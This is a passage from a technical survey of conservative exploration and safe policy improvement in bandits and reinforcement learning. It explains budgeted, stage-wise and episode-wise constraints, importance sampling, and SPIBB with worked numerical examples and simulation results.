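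Bounding the difference alone was not enough when the learner started with data only on the default. In runs of 200 rounds at α = 0.05, the learner fell back on the default in 94.1% of rounds with separate bounds and 91.8% when it bounded the difference. The rate stayed high because the learner fixed the amount each trial counted against the budget when it made the trial and never revised it. When Cheng's algorithm recalculated the whole history with current data, the rate fell to 12.1%. Recalculating with separate bounds, as the older algorithms do, still left it at 83.8%.

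The gain in reward was modest because the alternatives in this setting differed little from the default. The recalculating learner earned 1.9% more than the default, and the one with fixed charges earned 0.1% more. An unconstrained learner earned 2.7% more but broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs. Cheng's evidence comes only from simulations where the linear model is correct, and 200 rounds are too few to tell permanent deferral from a long delay.

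### Checking the total less often

Many managers look at the figures only every week or month, and Garcelon and colleagues show how a learner can use the time in between. If checkpoints come every T rounds, the learner may exceed its exploration budget now as long as playing the default until the next checkpoint would make up the shortfall.

With a default worth 0.5, α = 0.1 and checkpoints every 100 rounds, the learner can start with ten trials. Even if all ten are worth nothing, they fall 4.5 short of the required reward, and the remaining 90 default plays make up exactly that shortfall. Offsetting a worthless trial still takes nine default plays, but the learner can make them afterwards. If the early trials turn out well, it doesn't need to offset them. With α = 0, default plays would produce no surplus to offset failed trials, so checkpoints wouldn't end the permanent deferral.

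Garcelon and colleagues prove that once T, the time between checks, is large enough, the extra term in their regret bound disappears, leaving the bound for an unconstrained learner. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, the gap in regret between their algorithm and ordinary UCB narrowed as T increased. The joke recommender also came closer to its unconstrained counterpart as checks became rarer. The learner must know something about the schedule, such as the minimum time between checks or the distribution of that time. If a check could come in any round, the learner must again satisfy the constraint in every round.

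### Counting the rewards actually received

The constraint so far applies to expected reward, which the learner never observes, but a firm with debts to pay cares about the money it receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the rewards received to stay above the minimum at all times, with certainty rather than with high probability.

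This makes the budget easier to track, although it sounds stricter. The learner observes its past rewards exactly, so it needs no margin for past trials and only has to allow for the worst outcome of the next one. In the running example, it still builds up a surplus over nine default plays before trying the alternative. If that trial yields 1, the surplus rises by 0.55, which more than covers another trial that yields 0. For an alternative that yields 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, this learner would play the default only about 20 times on average, however long it ran. Conservative UCB needed about 1,470 default plays in the earlier calculation.

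The two guarantees differ because Du and colleagues' learner can use the extra reward from a lucky streak to make up for pulling a bad arm, which the expected-reward constraint does not allow. The method requires a default whose reward is either fixed and known or stays within a known range, and it requires a known minimum reward for the other arms. Under these assumptions, Du and colleagues prove that the constraint adds an amount of regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. In their simulations, with 24 to 144 arms and a default reward of 0.7, the added regret also levels off, and regret is clearly lower than with Conservative UCB.

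*SHPRR* (2026) applies a budget based on received rewards to a learner that can't fall back on the existing policy and must find the best arm within a limited number of pulls. Each pull reduces the budget by the benchmark's average reward minus the reward received. With a benchmark of 0.5 and a starting budget of 5, ten pulls with zero reward use up the whole budget, while a pull with a reward of 1 adds 0.5. The learner cannot rebuild its budget by deferring, so its success depends on finding good arms early and on the size of the starting budget, without which it could not risk a single pull.

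### When every round must be safe

A budget lets good rounds offset bad ones. In medicine that may be unacceptable, because one patient's gain doesn't make up for another's worse treatment. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) therefore uses a *stage-wise* constraint, which requires each round's expected reward to stay above a fixed floor with high probability.

With separate arms and no outside data, it would make deferral permanent for any α below 1. An untried arm counts as zero, which is under the floor, and no amount of earlier deferral changes that. Khezeli and Bitar avoid this by working with linear bandits whose arms can be blended, such as combinations of drugs in different proportions. When their learner can't safely play the arm that looks best, it plays a mixture:

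(1 − ρ) × a safe arm + ρ × a random arm

The safe arm is the default at first, but later the learner can use any arm whose lower bound is at least as high as the default's known minimum. The weight ρ on the random part is small enough that the mixture does not fall below the floor even if the random part is as bad as possible. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the default's reward is 2.24 and the floor is 80% of that, so the reward can fall by 0.448. Replacing the default with the worst possible arm would lower the reward by at most 2, so ρ can be as high as 0.224.

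These small random variations in the proportions let the learner estimate each drug's contribution and predict the results of combinations it has never tried. Repeating the default exactly would reveal only that combination's reward. The learner switches to the combination that looks best once that combination's lower bound is above the floor and the data cover every direction of variation well enough. Khezeli and Bitar prove that expected regret grows no faster than √T log T over T rounds. If the floor equalled the default's known minimum value, ρ would have to be zero and the learner would again be stuck repeating the default.

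They compared their algorithm with the one from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, which has to satisfy only a cumulative constraint, in 250 simulated runs. The cumulative algorithm broke the stage-wise floor early on, while theirs never did. The added safety made regret grow faster at first, and the growth slowed only as the algorithm gathered information.

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use the same kind of mixture but set the floor at (1 − α) times the default's reward. They prove that the number of times their learner plays the mixture grows only with log T, whereas Khezeli and Bitar's bound grows with √T. In one simulation, the default's reward was 0.5 and the floor was 0.4. The mixtures earned about 0.475 in the early rounds, and the reward rose as the learner moved to better actions. When the learner doesn't know the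 default's reward, the bound is less than four times as large.

A small α hurts more here than with a cumulative budget. In Moradipari and colleagues' algorithm, ρ is proportional to α. If the default is worth 0.5 and the unknown weights have length at most 1, ρ is about 3.3% at α = 0.1 and 0.33% at α = 0.01. A variation one tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many rounds to detect, so their bound on the number of mixture plays grows at least as fast as 1/α², and as fast as 1/α⁴ if the learner can't rule out that the default is already optimal. In Wu and colleagues' problem, which has a cumulative budget, the extra regret grows with 1/α.

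Researchers have since extended the stage-wise constraint to other settings. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) covers networks of agents that each observe only their own part of the problem but try to maximise the reward of the whole network. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the constraint to several related tasks at once. Both still rely on a linear relation between actions and rewards.

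That reliance limits where the method applies. A doctor can adjust a dose by 3%, but an editor can't blend two headlines. The editor could instead show the new headline to 3% of readers, which keeps the average above the floor but doesn't protect the readers who see it. If that is acceptable, the default itself can be randomized. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), the default chooses among the arms with fixed probabilities, all above zero, so deferring produces data on every arm. A default that picks a certain arm 1% of the time yields about ten trials of that arm in every thousand deferrals. The learner's total expected loss relative to the default grows at most logarithmically. The paper also cites a 2025 result in which that loss stays below a constant, again provided the default gives every action a positive probability.

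## Conservative exploration when actions have lasting effects

When actions change the state, a bad action can keep reducing reward after the learner has returned to the benchmark policy, whereas in a bandit it reduces reward only once. For example, a shop manager who orders too much stock in March may still be paying to store it in May, even after going back to the usual ordering rule in April.

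Garcelon and colleagues brought the exploration budget from bandits into this setting, where it is harder to define and to build up. When the learner returns to the benchmark, the budget may not grow for a while, because the benchmark restarts from a state it would not have reached by itself.

Lasting effects also have one advantage, which is that the agent can learn about other policies while it defers to the benchmark. If a policy differs from the benchmark in only one state, deferring produces data on most of what that policy does, but still none on actions the benchmark never takes.

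### Choosing the constraint

Garcelon and colleagues considered four ways to measure the total reward that the learner must keep above 1 − α times the benchmark's.

One way to define the constraint is to add up the *gain* of each policy the learner runs, meaning the average reward per step the policy would earn if it ran forever. But a policy with a high gain may earn little in its first hundred steps, so a learner could satisfy this constraint and still do badly over any period that matters to its owner.

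The opposite choice is to compare the rewards the learner actually receives with those the benchmark would have received. No learner can guarantee that it will satisfy this constraint, because even the optimal policy can be unlucky. Suppose that on each step the optimal policy earns 1 with probability 0.6, the benchmark independently earns 1 with probability 0.5, and each earns 0 otherwise. There is a 20% chance that the optimal policy gets 0 on the first step while the benchmark gets 1, which breaks the constraint immediately. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of time, so the constraint would keep getting looser. Du and colleagues' guarantee on received rewards in bandits relied on limits to how much the default's reward could vary.

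Averaging over luck solves that problem, but the average can be hard to estimate. The natural average covers every way the run might have gone, including the different policies the learner would have chosen after seeing different data. Because the learner sees only one run, it would have to estimate this average by simulating itself inside its imperfect model of the environment, and the error would grow with time.

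Garcelon and colleagues therefore treat the sequence of policies the learner has run as fixed. They require that at every step, with high probability, the sequence's expected total reward from the starting state be at least 1 − α times the benchmark's. The learner can check this version of the condition from its own data.

### Optimistic policy or benchmark

Their algorithm, CUCRL2, works in phases and runs one policy throughout each phase. At the start of a phase it does the following:

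1. It uses all the data so far, including data from deferral, to work out which reward averages and transition probabilities are still plausible.
2. It finds the policy with the highest gain in any plausible environment. This is the optimistic candidate.
3. It computes the lowest gain that the candidate has in any plausible environment.
4. It uses that lowest gain to estimate the budget at the end of the phase. If the estimate is zero or more, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it runs the benchmark.

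A phase can be at most one step longer than the previous one, so the learner can limit the cost of a bad candidate in advance. Each completed phase contributes

T × (g − (1 − α) × g_b) − s

to the estimated budget. T is the length of the phase, g is the lower bound on the gain of the policy it ran, and g_b is the benchmark's gain, which the learner knows. The last term, s, is the policy's *span*, the most that the starting state can change its total reward in the long run. The learner deducts the span because a phase might begin in the policy's worst state.

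It makes this deduction for benchmark phases too, so a short spell of deferral can lower the estimated budget. In one of Garcelon and colleagues' test problems, the benchmark has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With α = 0.1, each benchmark step adds 0.0565, so a phase of fewer than 12 steps adds less than the span deducted for it. If phases start at one step and lengthen as fast as the rule allows, the estimate first rises above zero after 300 steps of deferral. The learner needs about 900 steps before the budget allows it to try a candidate whose gain it counts as zero. With α = 0.01, it needs about 92,000. The wait may be shorter, since data from deferral can raise the candidate's lower bound above zero.

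CUCRL2's regret over T steps is of order √T, the same as for UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, so the constraint doesn't stop the learner from approaching the best policy. But the bound on the number of steps when it follows the benchmark also grows with √T, whereas the extra regret from deferral in Wu and colleagues' bandit problem grew only logarithmically. CUCRL2's bound on these steps also rises as α falls, with one term proportional to 1/α and another to 1/α².

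These results require that the learner can get from any state to any other under every policy, so the proof doesn't cover environments where a mistake is irreversible. The bound includes the longest average time needed to get from one state to another under any policy. UCRL2 requires only that *some* policy connects each pair of states. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this weaker condition is enough for a conservative learner.

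The problem is much simpler if the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, as a game does. Each of these *episodes* acts like one round of a bandit, with a whole policy in place of an arm. The bound on the number of benchmark episodes grows only with the square of a logarithm, but its constants are so large that the bound is of little use in practice. For the small grid that Garcelon and colleagues tested, it allows more than ten billion benchmark episodes, although the test lasted only about 3,000 episodes.

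The 2020 simulations give a better idea of the actual delay. In the main one, a shop with room for six items decides each month how many to order. The benchmark earns about 94% of the best possible gain. Over 70,000 steps, averaged across 100 runs, CUCRL2 first followed the benchmark, then alternated between it and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It made this transition sooner when α was larger. CUCRL2 never violated the constraint, while UCRL2 often did in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. In the grid test, with α = 0.05, the unconstrained learner violated the constraint in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

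In the shop test, the learner re-evaluated all its past policies with the latest data, as the most successful learner in Cheng's bandit simulations did. The regret proof doesn't cover this version of the algorithm, only a slightly different one.

### When every episode must be nearly as good

A robot learning to walk may break in a single bad episode, so it needs the equivalent of a stage-wise constraint. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the policy in every episode to have an expected total reward of at least γ, with high probability. Two quantities determine how hard this is:

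- κ (kappa) is the permitted loss, the benchmark's value minus γ.
- Δ₀ is the benchmark's shortfall, the best policy's value minus the benchmark's.

If the benchmark averages 2.0 per episode, the best policy averages 2.6, and γ is 1.8, then κ = 0.2 and Δ₀ = 0.6. The constraint applies to the policy's average, so an individual episode can still fall below 1.8.

The learner mixes the benchmark policy with an exploratory policy within each episode, much as Khezeli and Bitar's bandit learner mixes arms. It mixes the probabilities of choosing each policy's action, so the actions themselves don't have to be blendable. At a given step, it might take the benchmark's action with probability 7/8 and the exploratory policy's action otherwise.

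Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, first finds the optimistic policy. It then builds a range of candidates that follow the benchmark for the first few steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, and computes a lower confidence bound for each. With episodes of three steps, the result might look like this:

| Steps on the benchmark | Steps on the optimistic policy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
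| 3 | 0 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.90 |

The boldest candidate above γ = 1.8 is the one with two benchmark steps. StepMix mixes it with the next bolder one, giving the bolder one a weight of

(1.85 − 1.80) / (1.85 − 1.45) = 0.125

The learner therefore follows the benchmark at step 1 and the optimistic policy at step 3. At step 2 it follows the optimistic policy with probability 0.125 and the benchmark otherwise. The two candidates differ only at step 2, so the mixture's lower bound is the weighted average of their lower bounds, which is exactly 1.8. As data accumulate and the bounds rise, the learner follows the optimistic policy for more of the episode, until that policy passes the test by itself.

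StepMix doesn't require the benchmark's value as an input. At first, even the lower bound on the benchmark's value may be below γ, in which case the learner runs the benchmark. Each such episode tightens the bound. Once the bound rises above γ, the learner has a small surplus for exploration, which cannot exceed κ while the bound is valid.

### What happens as κ approaches zero

A smaller κ delays the first exploration, because the benchmark's margin must first shrink to less than κ. Li and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which StepMix runs anything other than the full optimistic policy is at most proportional to

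1/κ² + S/κ

where S is the number of states, apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing κ from 0.2 to 0.02 raises this bound by a factor of up to 100. For a fixed κ, though, the constraint adds only a term to the regret that barely grows with the number of episodes K, and the main term, of order √K, is the best possible even without a constraint.

At κ = 0 the bound is infinite, and whether the learner ever stops deferring depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark always takes the same action in each state, its own lower bound never rises above γ, and the learner will normally defer forever. If the benchmark takes every action some of the time, the data from deferral alone can eventually raise a better candidate's lower bound above γ, even though no loss is permitted.

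No algorithm can avoid some dependence on κ. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Yang and colleagues, which shows that even under the weaker cumulative constraint, any learner's worst-case regret includes a term proportional to Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). Li and colleagues say their own bound matches this up to a constant. That is true for fixed κ and Δ₀, but their 1/κ² term is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ, which grows without limit as κ approaches zero. With Δ₀ = 0.6 and κ = 0.02, the factor is 31. These results don't settle whether the stricter constraint makes the extra regret unavoidable or a better algorithm could eliminate it.

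In 2023 simulations with five states, five actions and three-step episodes, StepMix started with the benchmark policy, moved away from it as data accumulated, and reached the optimal policy in every setting without ever breaking the constraint. A higher γ delayed the move. The benchmarks all took every action with some positive probability, so the tests don't show how StepMix performs with a deterministic one.

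A second test compared StepMix with two algorithms designed for more general safety constraints. DOPE left the benchmark first but explored less efficiently and had much higher regret. OptPess-LP stayed on the benchmark throughout the run, and its regret grew linearly. Li and colleagues say it explored too little to find another policy it could show to be safe. However, OptPess-LP has a proven regret bound of order √K, which permanent deferral to an inferior benchmark would eventually exceed. If the theorem's conditions held in the test, the deferral was very long but not permanent.

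Li and colleagues also describe a simpler variant, EpsMix, which chooses between the benchmark and the optimistic policy at random at the start of each episode. It has the same regret bound and learned slightly faster in the tests. Its guarantee covers only the average over that random choice, so the policy it picks may be worth less than γ, which would make EpsMix a poor choice for the robot.

### Judging a new policy by old episodes

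CUCRL2 and StepMix keep separate statistics for every action in every state, which is impossible when the state varies continuously, as a car's position and speed do. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023), Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues instead estimate a new policy's value from whole episodes that earlier policies produced, without modelling the environment.

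Their method is *importance sampling*. Suppose the old policy chose action B 10% of the time and action A otherwise, and the new policy would choose B 20% of the time. In one-step episodes, the new policy would choose B twice as often, so the learner counts each B episode twice and each A episode 0.89 times (80% divided by 90%). The weighted average reward estimates what the new policy would earn. In longer episodes, the weight is the product of these ratios over all the steps. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

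The estimate becomes noisy when a few episodes carry most of the weight. Suppose episodes last ten steps and the new policy would choose B 90% of the time. It would choose B at every step in about 35% of its episodes, but the old policy produces only one such episode in ten billion. If one did occur, it would have a weight of about 3.5 billion. Until then, the data contain no example of the new policy's most common episode.

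In the simplest version of Daoudi and colleagues' error bound, the margin is proportional to the square root of the average squared weight, divided by the square root of the number of episodes. The average squared weight therefore shows how many times more data the learner needs than if the two policies were the same:

| New policy's probability of B | One-step episodes | Ten-step episodes |
|---|---|---|
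| 10% (same as the old policy) | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.8 | about 27,000 |
| 90% | 8.1 | about 1.2 billion |

A larger improvement is also easier to detect, which favours the bolder policy. If B is the better action and its benefits add up over the steps, raising its probability from 10% to 90% gains eight times as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. By the inverse-square rule, this cuts the data requirement by a factor of 64. In one-step episodes, that reduction outweighs the extra noise, so the bolder policy is easier to approve. In ten-step episodes, however, the noise raises the requirement by a factor of about 430 million. The policies that offer the largest improvements are therefore the hardest to approve when episodes are long and the improvement requires acting differently at many steps.

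### Using the estimates during learning

Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm, COPTIMIST, deals with this partly by pooling the episodes of all the policies it has run, so trying one policy improves the estimates for similar ones. The algorithm also caps very large weights, which reduces noise but introduces some bias.

It uses Conservative UCB's handover rule, with policies instead of arms and episodes instead of rounds. The budget that the agent builds up by deferring can therefore eventually become large enough for it to try a policy that it could not approve from the old data.

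Daoudi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed α above zero, the number of benchmark episodes grows at most polylogarithmically. Their proof assumes a limit on how far any policy can diverge from the mixture of earlier ones. A benchmark that never takes an action that a better policy needs would break this assumption, because weighting can't make up for missing episodes. The designer must therefore choose a set of policies that overlap enough.

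In the experiments with COPTIMIST, the overlap came from randomness in the policy's parameters. The learner draws them from a bell curve once per episode, and the weight compares only the probabilities of those draws, so it doesn't multiply over the steps. In a small grid world, a wider curve made the learner converge faster because it learned more from each episode about neighbouring policies. COPTIMIST and Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for fixed-length episodes both satisfied the constraint there. The latter had lower regret, which is the usual advantage of modelling the environment when it has only a few states.

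The second test was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. The benchmark earned 17 per episode and α was 0.5, so the learner had to average at least 8.5. The theoretical margins were far too wide to use. Even when Daoudi and colleagues capped them at 100, the learner found good policies but rarely ran them, and it needed more than 5,000 episodes to converge. This was because a policy with an estimated value of 17 counted as −83 after subtracting the margin. Running it once took 91.5 out of the budget, about as much as eleven benchmark episodes added.

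With the margin capped at 20, the same policy uses up the equivalent of less than two benchmark episodes. The learner then did almost as well as the unconstrained version and never broke the constraint in five runs. The unconstrained version learned faster but broke the constraint for part of the run. Daoudi and colleagues chose the cap by hand, however, and their safety proof doesn't apply to capped margins.

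For larger problems, a learned function that predicts a policy's total reward from stored experience replaces importance sampling. Several such functions are trained on different samples of the data, and the differences between their predictions measure uncertainty. On CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, the conservative version stayed close to the benchmark early on and still reached the maximum reward. The ordinary version fell well below the permitted level at first.

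On two simulated walking robots, the conservative learner was safe most of the time. The predictors tended to overestimate rewards, so Daoudi and colleagues had to tighten the permitted loss to keep the learner fully within the original limit. They also had to adjust the pessimism for each robot. For one, they subtracted five times the predictors' disagreement. For the other, they subtracted just the disagreement itself, because that learner needed more exploration to converge. Each of these deep-learning results comes from three runs.

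## Improving on a benchmark from a fixed dataset

A hospital with ten years of treatment records may want a better treatment policy but can't let a program experiment on patients. The program has to find a policy from the records alone, which researchers call *offline* reinforcement learning. Unlike the pessimist in the two-armed example, an offline learner gets the same data whatever it chooses, so caution doesn't reduce the evidence it has. But a cautious learner can still keep the benchmark forever if the records contain too little about other policies.

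### Why the highest estimate is often a fluke

Suppose the records cover a benchmark arm with 1,000 trials and an average reward of 0.5, and 100 other arms with three trials each and a true success rate of 30%. Each of these other arms has a 2.7% chance of three successes in three trials, so the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 94%. In that case, a learner that picks the arm with the highest average chooses one with an estimate of 1.0 and a true average of 0.3. More data on the benchmark wouldn't prevent this. A pessimistic learner with δ = 0.05 subtracts 0.78 from the perfect record and 0.04 from the benchmark's average. This leaves 0.22 and 0.46, so it stays with the benchmark.

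The problem gets worse with more states because the number of policies grows exponentially. With 25 states and four actions, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to assign one action to each state. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have a huge number of bad policies, a few good ones, and too little data to judge most of them. A learner that ignores the uncertainty in its estimates will probably overestimate some of the bad policies and select one. Buckman and colleagues point to cases where such a learner does badly even with almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy.

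Their analysis depends on an asymmetry between the two kinds of error. Underestimating some good policies does little harm if the learner judges at least one good policy fairly. A single large overestimate can ruin the choice. Let w be the share of the uncertainty margin that the learner subtracts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). With high probability, the learner's shortfall from the best policy is at most the following sum, whichever comparison policy one puts into it:

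(comparison policy's own shortfall) + (1 + w) × (uncertainty about the comparison policy) + (1 − w) × (largest uncertainty about any policy)

At w = 0, the bound is small only if the data are informative about every policy. At w = 1, the last term disappears, so good data on one good policy are enough, but the middle term doubles. Buckman and colleagues say that the best w generally lies between these extremes.

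Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect of increasing the penalty in *best-of-N sampling*. In this method, a language model writes N answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. As N grows, the top score is more likely to be a fluke. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical answers, and used its prediction error, which is larger on unusual answers, as the penalty. They generated up to 512 answers per question with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On grade-school maths problems with all 512 answers, accuracy was 71.2% with no penalty, 76.0% with a penalty weight of 0.4 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. At 1.0 it fell to 79.8%, because the scores no longer counted and the system picked the most typical answer. On BigBench-Hard,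 a set of difficult non-mathematical problems, selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for score and penalty combined and 1.7% for the scores alone. The best amount of caution therefore depends on how reliable the scores are.

### Data on one good policy are enough

Rashidinejad and colleagues studied a pessimistic learner that has N recorded trials of a bandit and picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. They proved that its expected shortfall is at most of order √(C*/N), apart from logarithmic factors, where C* is 1 divided by the share of the trials that went to the best arm. Since N/C* is the number of trials of the best arm, the shortfall is at most about as large as the confidence margin on that arm. Having very few trials of the other arms doesn't make the bound worse.

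As long as all the confidence intervals hold, the learner loses at most two of the best arm's margins. The chosen arm's true average is at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's because the learner picks the arm with the highest lower bound. The best arm's lower bound is at most two margins below its true average. If the best arm had 1,000 of 100,000 trials, the loss is at most about 0.09 at δ = 0.05, before any correction for the number of arms.

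If the best arm had no trials, C* is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing relative to that arm. The same argument works with the benchmark in place of the best arm, so the pessimist still does almost as well as the benchmark, though it may do no better.

With several states, C* is the largest ratio of how often the best policy would take an action in a state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. The bound also grows with the number of states S and the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − discount factor), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The bound is of order √(S C* H⁵/N), except when the data come almost entirely from the best policy. At a discount factor of 0.95, H is 20 and H⁵ is 3.2 million. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove a minimum shortfall for any method, and its corresponding term has H³ instead of H⁵, so a better method or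 proof might reduce the data requirement by a factor of up to H², or 400 here.

Imitation is hard to beat when the data come mostly from a good policy. If more than half of the trials went to the best arm, the shortfall of a learner that picks the most-played arm shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule can't be optimal in both this case and the others unless the designer knows in advance which case applies.

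### Tests that return the old policy

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm keeps the old policy unless a lower bound on the new one's performance reaches the required level. How much data it needs depends on how it computes that bound, and they tried three methods. The first is a concentration inequality like Hoeffding's, which assumes nothing about the shape of the reward distribution. The second, Student's t-test, assumes the average follows a bell curve. The third, the bootstrap, resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies.

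On MountainCar, the hill-climbing task from the previous section, they set δ to 0.05 and required the new policy to match the old one. With 50 episodes, the concentration inequality never led to a change of policy in 100 trials. With 900 it produced improvements, and with 5,000 all three methods led to an optimal policy. The bootstrap needed the least data. In a version of the algorithm that repeats the test as data come in, the bootstrap allowed improvements after as few as 50 episodes.

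A more careful search for candidates reduced the 900 episodes to 400. It considers only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and uses the data to decide how much of the new policy to include. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, an equal mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. Staying close to the old policy makes the search less likely to choose a candidate that looks good by luck and then fails the test.

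The tests were stricter than the user had asked for. The user allowed a 5% chance of approving a policy that fell short, but this happened less than 0.6% of the time on MountainCar and never in a gridworld or in an advertising task based on real customer data. Tests this strict probably also reject many policies that would have been improvements.

No amount of data from the old policy is enough for actions that it never takes. All three methods rely on importance sampling, which counts the missing episodes as if they had earned the minimum reward. Suppose episodes last one step and the new policy takes an untried action half the time. Even if that action always earns the maximum reward, the new policy's estimated value will be at most half the maximum on average.

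*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) compares each candidate policy directly with the benchmark. A candidate's score is its return minus the benchmark's in the plausible environment where that difference is lowest, and the method chooses the candidate with the highest score. The benchmark always scores zero, so the chosen policy can't score below zero. But if every alternative would do slightly worse than the benchmark in some plausible environment, the method returns the benchmark. The paper gives an example in which the benchmark earns 1, the best policy earns 1 + 2ε for a positive ε, and returning the benchmark is still a solution to the optimization problem.

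### Copying the benchmark where data are scarce

A learner can decide whether to depart from the benchmark separately for each action in each state, instead of accepting or rejecting a whole policy. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a method called SPIBB that does this by setting a minimum number of examples. If the data contain fewer examples of an action in a state, SPIBB takes that action as often as the benchmark does. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that have at least the minimum.

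They illustrate the rule with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough samples? | Benchmark | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| D | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action D looks best, but its estimate could be a fluke, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 20%. The looser variant can lower the probability of a poorly sampled action but cannot raise it. Laroche and colleagues prove a safety guarantee only for the strict version, although the looser one did better in most of their tests.

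Strict SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have enough samples. With just one, there is no other action to take probability from. If the benchmark always takes the same action in each state, its data never include a second one, so SPIBB returns the benchmark however many episodes it has and defers permanently, even when a better policy exists.

Laroche and colleagues repeated their main test 100,000 times on a grid of 25 squares, where the benchmark is worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. An ordinary learner that treated its estimates as accurate beat the benchmark on average, but fairly often learned a disastrous policy, even from large datasets. This happened because the benchmark took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them.

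A learner that maximised its worst-case value did even worse. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were most plentiful, and ignored the goal. Pessimism about value can therefore make a learner do worse than the benchmark if the benchmark isn't its fallback. SPIBB avoids this by copying the benchmark where it is uncertain. Even in the worst 1% of runs, its looser variant did better on average than the benchmark.

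How much this caution hurts performance depends on the benchmark. In tests on randomly generated problems with 50 states, SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets when the benchmark was close to random, and the ordinary learner had better average and worst-case results. Only the SPIBB algorithms stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs when the benchmark was close to optimal.

Exact counts don't work when states vary continuously, so for a simulated helicopter Laroche and colleagues counted similar situations, giving closer ones more weight. An ordinary deep-learning agent trained on the recorded data did much worse than the benchmark. With a minimum count of 1 or more, SPIBB beat the benchmark on average over 300 runs. It also beat the benchmark in the worst 10% of runs once the minimum reached about 8.

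### Millions of samples in theory, ten in practice

The guarantee for SPIBB allows the new policy to fall short of the benchmark by at most ζ (zeta), with probability at least 1 − δ. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearrange it to find the minimum count it requires for each action in each state:

(32 V² H² / ζ²) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)

V is the largest possible total reward, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. For the 25-state grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 32 million samples of each action before SPIBB can change its probability. Even so, the permitted loss, ζ = 0.1, is half of the improvement available on that grid.

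Laroche and colleagues mostly used minimum counts between 5 and 20 in their experiments. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) settled on 10 as the best compromise in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, which is about three million times smaller than the theoretical figure for the grid. With a count of 10, the theorem would allow a loss of nearly 180 in a problem where the total reward can't exceed 1, so the case for such small counts is entirely experimental.

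The formula requires so much data partly because it allows every action to lead to any state. The factor 2^S is the number of possible sets of next states, and its logarithm grows in proportion to S. Wienhöft and colleagues avoid this by treating each move as a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the action lead to state 1? If not, did it lead to state 2? Each question involves only one unknown probability. This replaces the logarithm in the formula with ln(8S²A²/δ), which grows much more slowly. The series of questions appears only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs as before. With the other settings unchanged, the two formulas give these minimum counts:

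| States | Original guarantee | Wienhöft and colleagues' first bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million |

A second bound, based on a more exact interval for each yes-or-no probability, reduces the count further. It still requires more than 10 million samples for each action in each state in a problem with 100 states, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice. Neither improvement to the logarithm changes the rest of the formula, 32V²H²/ζ², which is 1.28 million here.

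The tighter bounds helped in simulations. Wienhöft and colleagues picked a practical minimum count, calculated the loss the original theorem allowed at that count, and used their own bounds to find a smaller count with the same allowed loss. On the grid, the version with the smallest count began to improve on the benchmark with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. However, the theorem's allowed loss at such counts is too large to offer useful protection, so although a lower threshold worked well in these tests, they don't prove that it was safe.

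### How long a rare action takes

How quickly each count rises depends on how often the benchmark reaches the state and takes the action. If a state comes up once in 10% of episodes and the benchmark takes a certain action there 1% of the time, the data contain one example of that action per 1,000 episodes on average. Collecting 100 samples then takes about 100,000 episodes, and the designer should plan for about 118,000 to be 95% sure of reaching 100.

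| Minimum count | Benchmark takes the action 10% of the time | 1% of the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 | No number suffices |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | No number suffices |
| 32 million | 3.2 billion | 32 billion | No number suffices |

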